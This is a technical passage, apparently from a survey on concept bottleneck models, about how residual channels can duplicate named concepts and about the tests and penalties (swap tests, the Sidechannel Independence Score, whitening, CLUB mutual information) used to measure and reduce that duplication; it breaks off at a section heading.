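Training on true concepts is probably the most important difference. The hybrids learned from predicted concepts, so the label predictor could shift weight from a concept to a copy of it in the residual without making its predictions worse. In the models of Havasi and colleagues, the label predictor learned from the true values, which are more reliable than any copy that contains prediction errors. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that models which predict concepts iteratively, as these do, implicitly penalise mistakes that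 remain when all the true concepts are given.

The problem that worried Koh and colleagues can still occur with true concepts. When much of the concept list is missing, the residual may learn the species itself instead of just the missing attributes. The label predictor then needs the named concepts only where the residual gets the species wrong.

A hard concept value has less room for the hidden information that a correction would erase. This matters because the jointly trained soft bottlenecks in the same study, which had no residual, quickly lost accuracy as the researchers corrected more concepts. Hard residual units also can't gain influence by taking larger values, but together they can still carry a lot of information. The residual had 100 yes-or-no units, and just eight such units have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code.

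The residuals also differed in size, with 1,680 dimensions on CUB in one study and 100 in the other. A CUB group contains four attributes on average, so 100 dimensions amount to between 12 and 25 per concept in a model trained on one or two groups, but fewer than one per concept in a model trained on nearly all of them. Corrections had the least effect where this ratio was highest, as the crow example would lead us to expect. However, the birdwatcher also has less to correct in a model with only a few concepts, so the pattern is weak evidence that the residual's size matters.

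The autoregressive predictor may also account for some of the difference. If confirming a black wing also improves the model's estimate of the back, one correction has a larger effect, whether or not the model has a residual.

Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the 2022 results cannot show how much each contributed. Later work has tested some of them more directly. Zabounidis and colleagues used four datasets to compare ways of separating concepts from the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga found that hybrids with a small residual still responded to corrections. Hybrids with a 500-dimension residual did not respond when trained on the joint loss alone, but they did when training also penalised errors made with all the true concepts in place.

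## Testing whether the named concepts still control the decision

To test whether a label predictor follows the concepts or the residual, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed, because accuracy on ordinary inputs does not distinguish the two cases. Zabounidis and colleagues substitute the true concepts, the concepts from a random other input, or the residual from a random other input. Debot and Marra add bottleneck mode, which replaces the residual with something that does not depend on the input. They summarise the result in the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), the share of inputs on which the full model and its bottleneck mode give the same prediction.

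Which results are good depends on whether the concept set is complete. In the CIFAR-100 example, knowing the superclass still leaves five possible classes. Two models could both classify every image correctly but use their residuals differently. Model A uses its residual only to pick one of the five classes within the superclass. In model B, the residual identifies the class by itself and the label predictor ignores the superclass. The table shows the calculated results for both, next to those of a model with a complete concept set that doesn't use its residual.

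| Test | Complete set, residual unused | CIFAR-100, model A | CIFAR-100, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with true concepts | T | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with another input's concepts | near chance | 5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with another input's residual | unchanged | 20% | 1% |
| SIS | 100% | 20% | 1% |

T is again the accuracy of a label predictor that receives the true concept values. Model A scores 5% when given another image's superclass, because one image in 20 has the right superclass. It scores 20% when given another image's residual, because one residual in five gives the right class.

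### True concepts

To produce an intervention curve, one corrects the concepts step by step while keeping the residual fixed. If the concept set is complete, the curve should end at T, and if it ends lower, the residual is probably overriding correct concept values. If the set is incomplete, the curve should end above T because the residual supplies some of the information the concepts lack. Zabounidis and colleagues know of no benchmark for how far above T it should end.

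The end of the curve also gives a single number, which Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call the intervention score:

S_int = T − (accuracy after correcting every concept).

They treat poor accuracy under correction as proof that a bottleneck leaks, but do not treat good accuracy as proof that it doesn't. The first claim is too strong if the corrected values lie outside the range the label predictor was trained on. The score also assumes that the model has no residual. On the 22-concept birds data, T is 84.91% and the residual model of Marcou and colleagues exceeds 90% after correction, so its S_int is below −0.05. For such a model, a score of zero would no longer mean that corrections work as well as they should.

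A rising curve does not prove that a model relies little on its residual. If model A sometimes predicted the wrong superclass, correcting it would fix those images and raise the curve, but the residual would still choose among five classes for every image. Debot and Marra make the more general point that a model can rely heavily on its concepts and still keep much of the information about the label in its residual. Zabounidis and colleagues also found that the curve can hide duplication. Two of their models for CUB reached 96% with true concepts, but with random concepts one fell to 19% and the other only to 60%.

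A rising accuracy curve can also mislead in concept embedding models, where a correction selects one of two vectors computed from the image. If training includes random corrections, the network can learn to put more information about the label into whichever vector matches the true concept value. Accuracy then rises partly because each correction selects the more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

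### Concepts from another input

This test replaces an image's predicted concepts with those of another image chosen at random, keeps the original residual, and checks whether the model still gives the original label. If the set of concepts is complete, accuracy should fall to about chance, which is 0.5% for 200 equally common species. Any accuracy well above that must come from the residual.

When the concept set is incomplete, how far accuracy should fall depends on what the residual contains. Model A's residual helps predict the label only when combined with the superclass, so accuracy falls almost to chance. If the residual contains evidence about the label that is useful by itself, accuracy should fall only by as much as the concepts had contributed.

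High accuracy under this test can have a harmless cause, since a model gains little from using concepts that carry almost no information about the label. To rule this out, Zabounidis and colleagues suggest comparing a strict bottleneck's accuracy with chance. A low score can also mislead, because the test measures whether the concepts can overturn a decision, not whether the residual can. Model A scores only 5%, although it needs its residual for every decision.

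### The residual from another input

In this test, each image keeps its own concepts but gets the residual of another image chosen at random. If the concept set is complete, accuracy should not change. If it is incomplete, accuracy should fall, and the result can be compared with S, the accuracy of a strict bottleneck. Model A falls to 20%, exactly the accuracy that the superclass alone supports. Model B falls to 1%, which shows that it had also been using the residual to identify the superclass.

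Replacing a bird's residual with another bird's may exaggerate the model's reliance on the residual, because the replacement contains information about the wrong bird and the label predictor may not have been trained on that combination of concepts and residual. When the concept set is incomplete, a moderate fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether the residual supplied new information or repeated a concept.

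### Bottleneck mode and the Sidechannel Independence Score

Bottleneck mode avoids inserting information about a particular wrong bird. In the scheme of Debot and Marra, a model normally computes

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(r|x) · p(y|c, r),

summing over all concept values c and residual values r. Bottleneck mode replaces p(r|x) with a fixed distribution p(r), so the input can affect the label only through the concepts. The simplest p(r) is the distribution of residuals over the training set. For a vector residual, this would mean running the label predictor once for every training example, so they use the average residual instead. Another option is to learn a constant replacement during training.

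If ŷ(x) is the full model's prediction and ȳ(x) the prediction in bottleneck mode, then

SIS = P(ŷ(x) = ȳ(x)).

SIS measures agreement rather than accuracy, so two identical wrong answers count in its favour.

A model with a complete concept set can reach an SIS of 100% without losing accuracy, provided its label predictor can compute the label from the concepts. A linear label predictor can't do this in the XOR example, so the model's SIS stays low even though no concept is missing.

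With an incomplete concept set, an accurate model cannot have a perfect SIS. Whenever the full model is right and bottleneck mode is wrong, the two disagree, so SIS is at most 1 minus the difference between their accuracies. On the animal data with nine concepts, the black box was 24.3 points more accurate than the strict bottleneck. A residual model that matched the black box's accuracy as a full model and the strict bottleneck's accuracy in bottleneck mode would have an SIS of at most 75.7%. A lower SIS would suggest that the residual does more than close the accuracy gap.

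SIS can be misleadingly high when the label has many outputs. In the MNIST-Addition models, each of the 19 possible sums is a separate output. If the full model answers 7 and bottleneck mode answers 8, they still agree on 17 of the 19 outputs, or 89%. Debot and Marra therefore count the two modes as agreeing on an input only if all the outputs match. A rare positive class causes a similar problem, because two modes that nearly always answer no will nearly always agree.

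### How precise a measured SIS is

SIS refers to all inputs the model might receive, but one can measure it only on a sample. Debot and Marra bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent values between 0 and 1. If SIS_n is the score measured on n inputs, then

P(|SIS_n − SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 1,000 inputs this is 0.043, so a measured SIS of 60% has a 95% interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. The paper gives 58% to 62%, which does not follow from the formula. An interval that narrow would need about 4,600 inputs. With 1,000, the inequality guarantees only 10% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but even the usual normal approximation gives ±3.0 points, wider than the paper's ±2.

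The bound also requires independent inputs. The OAI data contain almost nine knee observations per patient on average, and observations of the same patient tend to be alike, so testing one observation per patient would be safer. The interval doesn't cover differences between training runs, so measuring SIS on several trained copies of the model helps.

### The tests on the crow example

The crow model computes the score a·c + b·r − 2, where c is the predicted value of "black wing" and r is the residual. Suppose half the photographs show crows, only crows have black wings, and the concept predictor is wrong for 10% of crows and 10% of other birds. In the first four rows below, r copies the predicted concept.

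The last row uses a different task, in which a crow must have both a black wing and a black bill. Bill color is not a named concept, but r records it without error. Half the birds have black wings and half have black bills, independently of each other.

| Weights | Normal accuracy | True concepts | Another input's concepts | Another input's residual | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 0 | 90% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
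| a = 3, b = 1 | 90% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| a = 1, b = 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| a = −1, b = 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| a = 1.5, b = 1.5 (r is the bill) | 95% | 100% | 75% | 72.5% | 75% |

With a = 1 and b = 3, the copy controls the decision. The true-concept test and both swaps detect this, but SIS is still 100%. The average residual is 0.5, so the score in bottleneck mode becomes c − 0.5, and even a small weight on c is enough to give the right answer. Here, SIS shows only that the concept could have produced the decision. SIS also depends on the share of photographs that show crows. If that share were only a fifth, the average residual would be 0.26, bottleneck mode would always answer no, and SIS would be 74%.

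With a = −1 and b = 5, a correct answer from the birdwatcher lowers the score. The first three tests give the same results as for a = 1, and only SIS reveals the wrong sign.

No test in the table distinguishes a = 3 from a = 4, because a copy with the smaller weight never changes a decision in this example. The copy does reduce the effect of a correction from four points to three, which could matter where several attributes together determine the species. Measuring the change in the score as well as the decision would reveal this reduction.

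The model with no named concept for the bill has a rising intervention curve, but a quarter of its decisions change in bottleneck mode. The model isn't at fault, because nobody can identify these crows from their wings alone. Interpreting a low SIS therefore requires checking for missing concepts.

### Choices that change the results

The order of corrections affects the shape of the curve. If the model predicts one of CUB's 28 attribute groups wrongly, correcting the groups in random order reaches it after 14.5 steps on average. Starting with the least certain predictions may reach it at once, which makes the curve steeper for the same model. Debot and Marra use a random order. The order doesn't change the end of the curve, so it doesn't change S_int.

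It also matters whether each step corrects one concept or a whole group. Ten steps on CUB change ten attributes when they are corrected singly and about 40 when they are corrected by group, so it is better to plot accuracy against the share of concepts corrected. Correcting attributes singly can also produce contradictory concept values. If the model has predicted a brown wing and someone sets only "black wing" to yes, the label predictor receives yes for both colors.

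Values outside the training range can make a weak concept look strong. In the crow model with a = 1 and b = 3, setting c to 1 leaves the misjudged crow's score at −1, but setting it to 3 raises the score to +1 and changes the answer. No photograph produces a 3, so that change doesn't show how much the concept affects decisions in normal use. A nonlinear label predictor's response to such a value is also hard to predict. Debot and Marra avoid the problem by rounding concept predictions to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives them, both in training and in use.

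Taking the concept values from another image keeps each value within its normal range and gives a realistic profile, though that profile may not be realistic in combination with the residual. The result depends on which images are drawn, so it should be averaged over several draws.

SIS depends on what replaces the residual. Predicting r from c, as the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues does, would give all four copying models in the table an SIS of 100%, including the one with the wrong sign. Debot and Marra reject this option because it puts another neural network between the concepts and the label. They use the average residual for ordinary models but a learned constant for models trained with a penalty on low SIS, which may explain part of the difference they report between the two groups.

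### Statistical leakage scores

The tests so far change a model's inputs and observe its decisions. Leakage scores instead measure what the concept units contain. The concepts-task leakage score of Parisini and colleagues compares how much a predicted concept ĉ_i and its true label c_i each reveal about the task label y:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the entropy of the label, the total uncertainty about it. If the true wing colour removes 20% of the uncertainty about the species and the predicted value removes 50%, the score is 0.3. A negative difference counts as zero because it means the model has learned the concept badly, not that information has leaked.

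The interconcept leakage score makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

The score for a pair of concepts is positive when their predicted values share more information than their true values do. Both scores are averages, one over concepts and the other over pairs. The researchers say that one model leaks more than another if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. They draw no conclusion if one score is higher and the other is lower.

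These scores can detect differences that accuracy doesn't show. On an artificial image dataset, two bottlenecks both predicted the concepts and the task with 100% accuracy. When every concept was corrected, one model kept its accuracy and the other had an S_int of 0.674. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model.

Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation with S_int ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. It ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older score, which trains small networks to predict each true concept from every concept unit. The models differed mainly in how strongly training weighted the concepts and in whether they used probabilities or logits. Some correlation is unsurprising, because weak concept training increases leakage and makes corrections less effective.

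None of the models in this comparison had a residual, and CTL and ICL cannot detect duplication in one. In the crow example, CTL is zero for every choice of the weights a and b, because changing them doesn't change c.

One could instead measure the mutual information between the concepts and the residual, but Parisini and colleagues show that estimates of mutual information tend to increase with the number of dimensions. A wide residual may therefore appear to share more information with the concepts than a narrow one, even if it doesn't.

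Zabounidis and colleagues compared models with residuals of equal width to test how well estimates of the mutual information between concepts and residual predicted accuracy when the models were given the true concepts. On CIFAR-100, the estimates explained 88% of the variation in this accuracy among models with eight residual dimensions, but only 5% among those with two. Simple correlation between concepts and residual was a worse predictor than mutual information at most widths on CIFAR-100, but a better one at five of the seven widths on CUB. A low estimate is therefore useful supporting evidence that the concepts still control the decision, but it can't replace the swap tests.

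### The concept integrity score

Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, examine the image features from which a model predicts its concepts. They sort the filters in one layer of a convolutional network, each of which responds to some visual pattern, into 16 groups, so that filters in the same group tend to be active on the same images. They then calculate how strongly each filter's activity correlates with each concept label.

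Group coherence is high when the filters in a group correlate most strongly with the same concept. Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group. The concept integrity score is the square root of their product. On CUB, an ordinary bottleneck has a coherence of 0.610 and a coverage of 0.409, which gives a score of 0.500. A concept embedding model is slightly more accurate on both concepts and species but scores only 0.362, because its filters for each concept are more scattered across groups.

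The score depends heavily on the number of groups. For a model trained to keep related filters together, it falls from 0.693 with eight groups to 0.383 with 64. It is also computed without the label predictor, so it could not distinguish between the crow models either.

Huang and colleagues also compared interventions that insert true concept values with ones that insert corrupted values. On CUB, the model trained for integrity gained almost as much accuracy from true values as the ordinary bottleneck did, and more than the concept embedding model. When every concept value was corrupted, the model trained for integrity lost more accuracy than the concept embedding model. The patterns on AwA2 and CelebA were similar.

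Testing with both correct and wrong concept values is useful because a model that improves with correct values but loses little accuracy with wrong ones must have another source of information about the label. Corrupting every value can produce a combination unlike any bird in the training data, so substituting another bird's values is the more realistic test.

The link between integrity and control is weak. On CUB, the ordinary bottleneck gained slightly more from correct values than the model trained for integrity, despite having a lower integrity score (0.500 against 0.617). Each curve also comes from a single training run, and the researchers claim only an association.

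## Training the residual not to repeat the concepts

Correcting a concept has less effect when the residual also holds an estimate of it. One remedy is to train the residual to carry no information about the named concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways of doing this: whitening, a covariance penalty and a mutual-information penalty. These methods differ in the kinds of statistical dependence they can remove.

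### Whitening

Whitening is a linear transformation that gives every dimension a variance of one and removes the covariance between any two dimensions. Let x be one example's concept values followed by its residual values. The network computes

x′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (x − μ),

where μ is the average of x over the current batch of training examples, the columns of D are the eigenvectors of the batch's covariance matrix, and Λ contains the eigenvalues.

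Suppose a concept c and a single residual dimension r each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Measured from their averages, the whitened values are

c′ = 1.49c − 0.75r,

r′ = 1.49r − 0.75c.

The whitened values c′ and r′ are uncorrelated, but c′, the unit named after the concept, now contains some of the residual. Correcting c before whitening changes both c′ and r′, whereas correcting c′ afterwards leaves the old value of c in r′.

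In practice, the models use iterative normalization, a method from 2019 that approximates the transformation in T steps. More steps remove more of the correlation but can make training unstable, so T is sometimes as low as 2. Two steps reduce the correlation in the example above from 0.80 to 0.42, but in a larger layer they can remove almost none of it. If 112 concepts and 64 residual dimensions formed 88 pairs like this one, the correlation within each pair would still be 0.80 after two steps. The larger layer needs many steps because the method first divides the covariance matrix by the sum of its eigenvalues, which makes each eigenvalue very small.

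The idea of whitening a residual came from robotics. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of simulated robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. The concepts included which opponent to chase and the opponents' positions. The defenders won 83% of two-against-two games with all five concepts and no residual. They won 51% with three concepts and a whitened residual of 23 dimensions, with large differences between training runs. Correcting the concepts at every step raised these rates to 84% and 55%.

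On real robots, corrections raised the win rate from 25% to 95% for models without a residual but lowered it from 10% to zero for models with one. The models with a residual also lacked the two most important concepts, the opponents' position and orientation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whitening.

### Penalising covariance

A covariance penalty leaves the network's structure alone and adds a term to the training loss. Let C be a matrix of concept values with one row for each of the b examples in a batch, and R the same for the residual. Zabounidis and colleagues define

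Cov = (1/b) CᵀR,

L_decorr = Σ_{i≠j} (Cov_ij)².

For Cov to be a covariance, the columns of C or R must each average zero. The restriction to i ≠ j is also odd, because the rows here are concepts and the columns are residual dimensions, so the entry with i = j = 1 is the covariance between the first concept and the first residual dimension. The restriction makes sense for an ordinary covariance matrix, where the entries with i = j are variances.

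As printed, the formula lets residual dimension 1 copy concept 1, dimension 2 copy concept 2, and so on. If the concepts were uncorrelated with each other, 64 residual dimensions could copy 64 bird attributes without any penalty. This may be a misprint, since the stated aim is to separate the two layers. But if the experiments used this formula, that would help explain why the penalty had so little effect.

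The penalty also depends on the residual's scale. Dividing the residual by 100 reduces the penalty by a factor of 10,000, and the label predictor can undo the change by multiplying its weights on the residual by 100. Whitening prevents this because it fixes the variance of every dimension.

Even a correct covariance penalty detects only linear dependence. Consider three bird species, one concept and one residual dimension:

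| Species | Share of photographs | Black wing, c | Residual, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1 | +1 |
| B | 25% | 1 | −1 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The average of r is zero both for birds with black wings and for the others, so the covariance between c and r is zero. But c = r², so r determines the wing colour exactly, and the two variables share one bit of information, which is all the information in c.

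A linear label predictor can use this by giving A the score r, B the score −r and C a constant score of 0.5. It then identifies all three species without using c, so correcting the wing colour has no effect. The residual only needed to distinguish A from B, which takes half a bit on average, but it also learned the wing colour.

### Penalising mutual information

The mutual information I(C;R) is zero only if the concepts and the residual are independent, so penalising it would also remove nonlinear copies. It is hard to calculate for large vectors, though, and many estimators give a lower bound. Pushing down a lower bound need not reduce the quantity itself. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, derived an upper bound instead:

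I(C;R) ≤ E_(c,r)[log p(r|c)] − E_c E_r[log p(r|c)].

The first average is over real pairs, where the concepts and the residual belong to the same example. The second is over mismatched pairs, which combine the concepts of one example with the residual of another. If the concepts and the residual are statistically independent, the two averages are equal and the bound is zero.

This is an upper bound on the mutual information, which equals E[log p(r|c)] − E[log p(r)]. The probability p(r) is the average of p(r|c) over all concept values, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Replacing log p(r) with the average of log p(r|c) can therefore only subtract the same amount or less, so the result is at least as large as the mutual information.

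The bound can be far above the true mutual information. Suppose a concept holds for half the birds and a yes-or-no residual unit agrees with it 90% of the time. The average of log₂ p(r|c) is −0.47 over real pairs and −1.74 over mismatched ones. The bound is the difference, 1.27 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.53 bits.

In a neural network p(r|c) is unknown, so a second network q estimates it. Training alternates between two losses:

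L_variational = −E_(c,r)[log q(r|c)],

L_MI = E_(c,r)[log q(r|c)] − E_c E_r[log q(r|c)].

Minimising L_variational trains q to predict the residual from the concepts. Minimising L_MI then changes the residual so that q assigns real pairs of concepts and residual no higher likelihood than mismatched ones.

With an estimated q, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If KL(p‖q) measures how badly q fits a distribution p, then

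estimate = I(C;R) + KL(mismatched pairs‖q) − KL(real pairs‖q).

The estimate is an upper bound only if q fits the real pairs at least as well as the mismatched ones. Cheng and colleagues show that when it doesn't, the estimate is still within ε of the true value if q differs from the true p(r|c) by at most ε.

A poor q can miss a dependence completely. Suppose q models r as a normal distribution whose mean depends on c but whose variance is fixed. In the three-species example, the mean of r is zero for both wing colours, so the estimate is zero even though c and r share one bit of information. A network that also predicts the variance would detect the dependence. Training the residual to lower the estimate may even push it towards forms of dependence that q can't represent.

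### Results on four datasets

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the three methods with semi-independent training, which stops the task loss from pushing extra information into the concept units. The experiment therefore concerns only overlap between the concepts and the residual. One pretrained image network produced both. The label predictor had one layer for CIFAR-100 and CUB, and three for the knee X-rays. Residual sizes were 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64.

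The table gives average accuracies over three training runs. "Random" means that the values came from another input.

| Dataset and method | Normal | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100**, strict bottleneck | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Plain residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Covariance penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
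| Information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| **CUB**, strict bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Plain residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| **CUB without majority voting**, strict bottleneck | 47% | 37% | 2% | – |
| Plain residual | 76% | 77% | 74% | 2% |
| Covariance penalty | 76% | 77% | 72% | 2% |
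| Whitening | 77% | 79% | 74% | 2% |
| Information penalty | 73% | 75% | 54% | 5% |
| **OAI**, strict bottleneck | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| Plain residual | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| Covariance penalty | 72% | 82% | 56% | 57% |
| Whitening | 71% | 90% | 38% | 56% |
| Information penalty | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

On CUB, the plain residual model loses only four points of accuracy when it receives another bird's concepts, so it hardly uses them. Training with the information penalty makes the model rely on the concepts much more, lowering accuracy under this test from 75% to 19% and normal accuracy by three points. However, the residual still influences many of this model's decisions, since replacing it with another bird's lowers accuracy from 76% to 44%.

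On the OAI knee X-rays, the model with the information penalty behaves almost like a strict bottleneck. Replacing a patient's residual with another patient's changes its accuracy by only one point. But it is two points less accurate than the strict bottleneck in normal use, and slightly less accurate when given the true concepts. CUB and OAI both have complete concept sets, and the penalised residual offers little that a strict bottleneck lacks on either dataset.

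CIFAR-100 is a better test because an image's superclass does not determine its class, so the residual has information to add. The information penalty does not lower the model's accuracy, and it raises accuracy with true concepts from 72% to 83%. With a random residual, the model scores 11%, the same as the strict bottleneck, as expected if the residual only chooses among the classes within a superclass.

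The residual probably still overlaps somewhat with the concepts. A strict bottleneck that can only guess within the superclass and scores 11% must predict the superclass correctly about 55% of the time. The penalised model is right 60% of the time, so its residual must sometimes make up for a wrong superclass prediction.

On CUB without majority voting, the information penalty lowers accuracy by three points and doesn't improve accuracy when the model is given the true concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that the concept labels are too noisy to be useful, so separating the residual from the concepts only forces the model to rely on incorrect concepts. That overstates the problem, since a strict bottleneck scores 37% with these labels and chance is 0.5%, but the photographs clearly contain much more information about the species than the labels do.

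The effect of residual size also depended on the method. On CUB and OAI, as the residual grew, accuracy with true concepts stayed fairly stable with whitening or the information penalty but fell steadily with the covariance penalty or no penalty. On CIFAR-100, it peaked at about two residual dimensions with the covariance penalty or no penalty, but kept improving with size with the information penalty. On CUB without majority voting, it improved with size for every method, probably because the models made so little use of the concepts.

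### Whether dependence measures predict the effect of corrections

If removing dependence makes corrections work, models with less measured dependence should be more accurate when given true concepts. The table shows r², the share of the variation in that accuracy that each measure explained across the residual sizes Zabounidis and colleagues tested.

| Dataset | Correlation, range of r² | Mutual information, range of r² | Sizes at which mutual information did better |
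|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.05–0.88 | 5 of 6 |
| CUB | 0.28–0.70 | 0.02–0.60 | 2 of 7 |
| OAI | 0.05–0.53 | 0.39–0.83 | 6 of 7 |

Mutual information was the better predictor on two datasets, especially for larger residuals. These estimates are rough, however, because four kinds of residual and three runs give at most 12 models per size, and with 12 models an r² below about 0.33 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also estimated mutual information with CLUB, which they also used to train one of the four kinds, so part of the relationship may reflect a difference between that kind and the other three.

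### Missing information that is correlated with the concepts

All three methods treat any dependence between concepts and residual as a fault. But properties of real objects are often correlated. Suppose the named concepts include "black wing" but not bill colour. Half the birds have black wings, half have black bills, and in 90% of birds the wings and bill are either both black or both not black.

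A residual that correctly records bill colour then shares 0.53 bits of information with wing colour, and so does a residual that copies wing colour with 10% errors. An independence penalty cannot distinguish the residual that supplies the missing concept from the one that repeats a named concept.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much accuracy a linear model can lose when the parts of its representation must be independent. The model estimates two quantities with a correlation of 0.8 from noisy measurements. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results correspond to 0.1.) Ordinary regression explains 91.9% of the quantities' variance. Requiring the two estimates to be independent reduces this to 69.8%, because independent estimates cannot both match correlated quantities.

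One proposal is to penalise conditional mutual information instead, which measures what two parts share among examples with the same value of a known attribute. A linear model trained this way explains 90.9% of the variance, and still does when the correlation between the two quantities disappears at test time, whereas ordinary regression drops to 87.6%.

In the bird example, one would measure how much information the residual contains about wing colour among birds with the same bill colour. The table compares this quantity with ordinary mutual information for four possible residuals.

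| What the residual records | Information shared with wing colour | The same, among birds with equal bill colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bill colour | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Wing colour with 10% errors | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Wing colour without errors | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Whether wing and bill colours match | 0 | 0.47 bits |

The last row shows that a residual can be independent of the concepts and still carry the information they lack. Whether the colours match is independent of wing colour, and together with wing colour it determines bill colour. A flexible enough model could therefore satisfy an independence penalty without losing accuracy.

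However, corrections can cause errors in such a model. Suppose glare makes a black wing look grey on a bird with a black bill. If the residual network also misreads the wing as grey, it records a mismatch between wing and bill, and the model correctly infers a black bill from the grey wing and the mismatch. When the birdwatcher corrects the wing to black, the residual still records a mismatch, so the model now infers that the bill is not black. The correction would not have caused this error if the residual had recorded bill colour itself.

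The conditional penalty favours the right residual here, but computing it requires labels for bill colour, which is the missing concept. Conditioning on the species instead doesn't work on CUB with majority voting, because all birds of a species then have the same attribute labels. Within a species, the residual therefore can't share any information with those labels, whatever it contains. Funke and colleagues also report gains with weaker supervision, so a small set of labels for the missing property might be enough, but they did not test concept bottlenecks.

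Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage also don't require the residual to be independent of the concepts. Sufficiency requires the residual to contain all the label information that the concepts lack, I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). Localisation requires each predicted concept to add as much information about the label, beyond the residual and the other predicted concepts, as the true concept adds beyond the other true concepts. A residual may therefore be correlated with the concepts as long as it doesn't make them redundant.

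Those conditions do not guarantee safe corrections either. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. For example, if the concept predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the shortfall in sufficiency can be as small as 0.08 bits. The proof assumes that the residual stays fixed during the correction, as it did in the glare example, where the correction moved the error from the wing to the bill.

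### Whether separation is necessary

Debot and Marra object that separating the residual from the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a model base its decisions on the concepts. A separated residual may still determine the decision using information unrelated to the concepts. Separation is also unnecessary when the label predictor does not use the residual, since any copies of the concepts in it then don't affect the decision.

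They add that making the residual independent of the concepts can sharply reduce accuracy when the residual compensates for a simple label predictor. One of their examples is the model whose extra channel selects a logic rule to apply to the concepts. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a channel independent of them can only select rules at random. Accuracy would also fall in the XOR example, where a linear label predictor needs the residual to combine the two concepts.

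The objection is correct if every decision is meant to rest on named concepts. But when the concept set is incomplete, an accurate model has to use its residual, and the aim is then for a correction to take effect despite it. A residual that repeats the corrected concept can weaken the correction, and the CIFAR-100 results suggest that removing the overlap helps. Debot and Marra themselves accept that separating the residual from the concepts brings some improvement.

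Debot and Marra's point about simple label predictors is a stronger reason for caution. If a linear layer or a set of short rules can't compute the label from the true concepts, an independence penalty will probably reduce accuracy. The size of the loss is uncertain because they argue this from examples and their experiments don't include such a penalty.

### Later work

Researchers have since adopted the idea more often than they have tested it. Marcou and colleagues compare their residual model with strict bottlenecks and concept embedding models, but not with a residual trained for independence. They argue that a residual should be neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them, so they model the covariance instead of removing it.

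Other methods separate different parts of a model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) penalises I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information about the input that concept unit Z_j carries beyond its label. An extra network predicts the unit's value from the true label, and the model is trained to make that prediction easier. This can keep information about the bill out of the "black wing" unit, but it doesn't stop a residual from copying wing colour.

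*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds the loss ‖CCᵀ − I‖² to make concept directions, the vectors that represent concepts in a network's hidden layer, perpendicular to each other. The rows of C are these directions. If the loss has too much weight, the directions become perpendicular but no longer represent their concepts.

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses an orthogonality loss, borrowed from image generators, to separate known from unknown concepts. The loss reduces the cosine similarity between the vectors for known and unknown concepts. But perpendicular vectors can contain the same information. If a concept has the value c = +1 or −1, the vectors (c, 0) and (0, c) are always perpendicular, although each determines the other.

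*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trains the unknown part of a language model to represent whatever the known concepts don't capture in its hidden state. This alone doesn't prevent repetition, so training also penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts. The penalty is normalised, which should make it harder to lower just by shrinking the unknown part. It changes only the unknown part during training, so it can't distort the known concepts. But like the other covariance methods, it measures only linear dependence and would miss the copy of wing colour in the three-species example.

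## Limiting how much the predictor uses the residual

Independence penalties restrict what the residual may contain. Another approach lets it contain anything, including copies of the concepts, but limits how much removing it changes the decision. Researchers have tried to do this either by switching the residual off at random during training or by penalizing differences between the predictions made with and without it.

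### Switching the residual off at random

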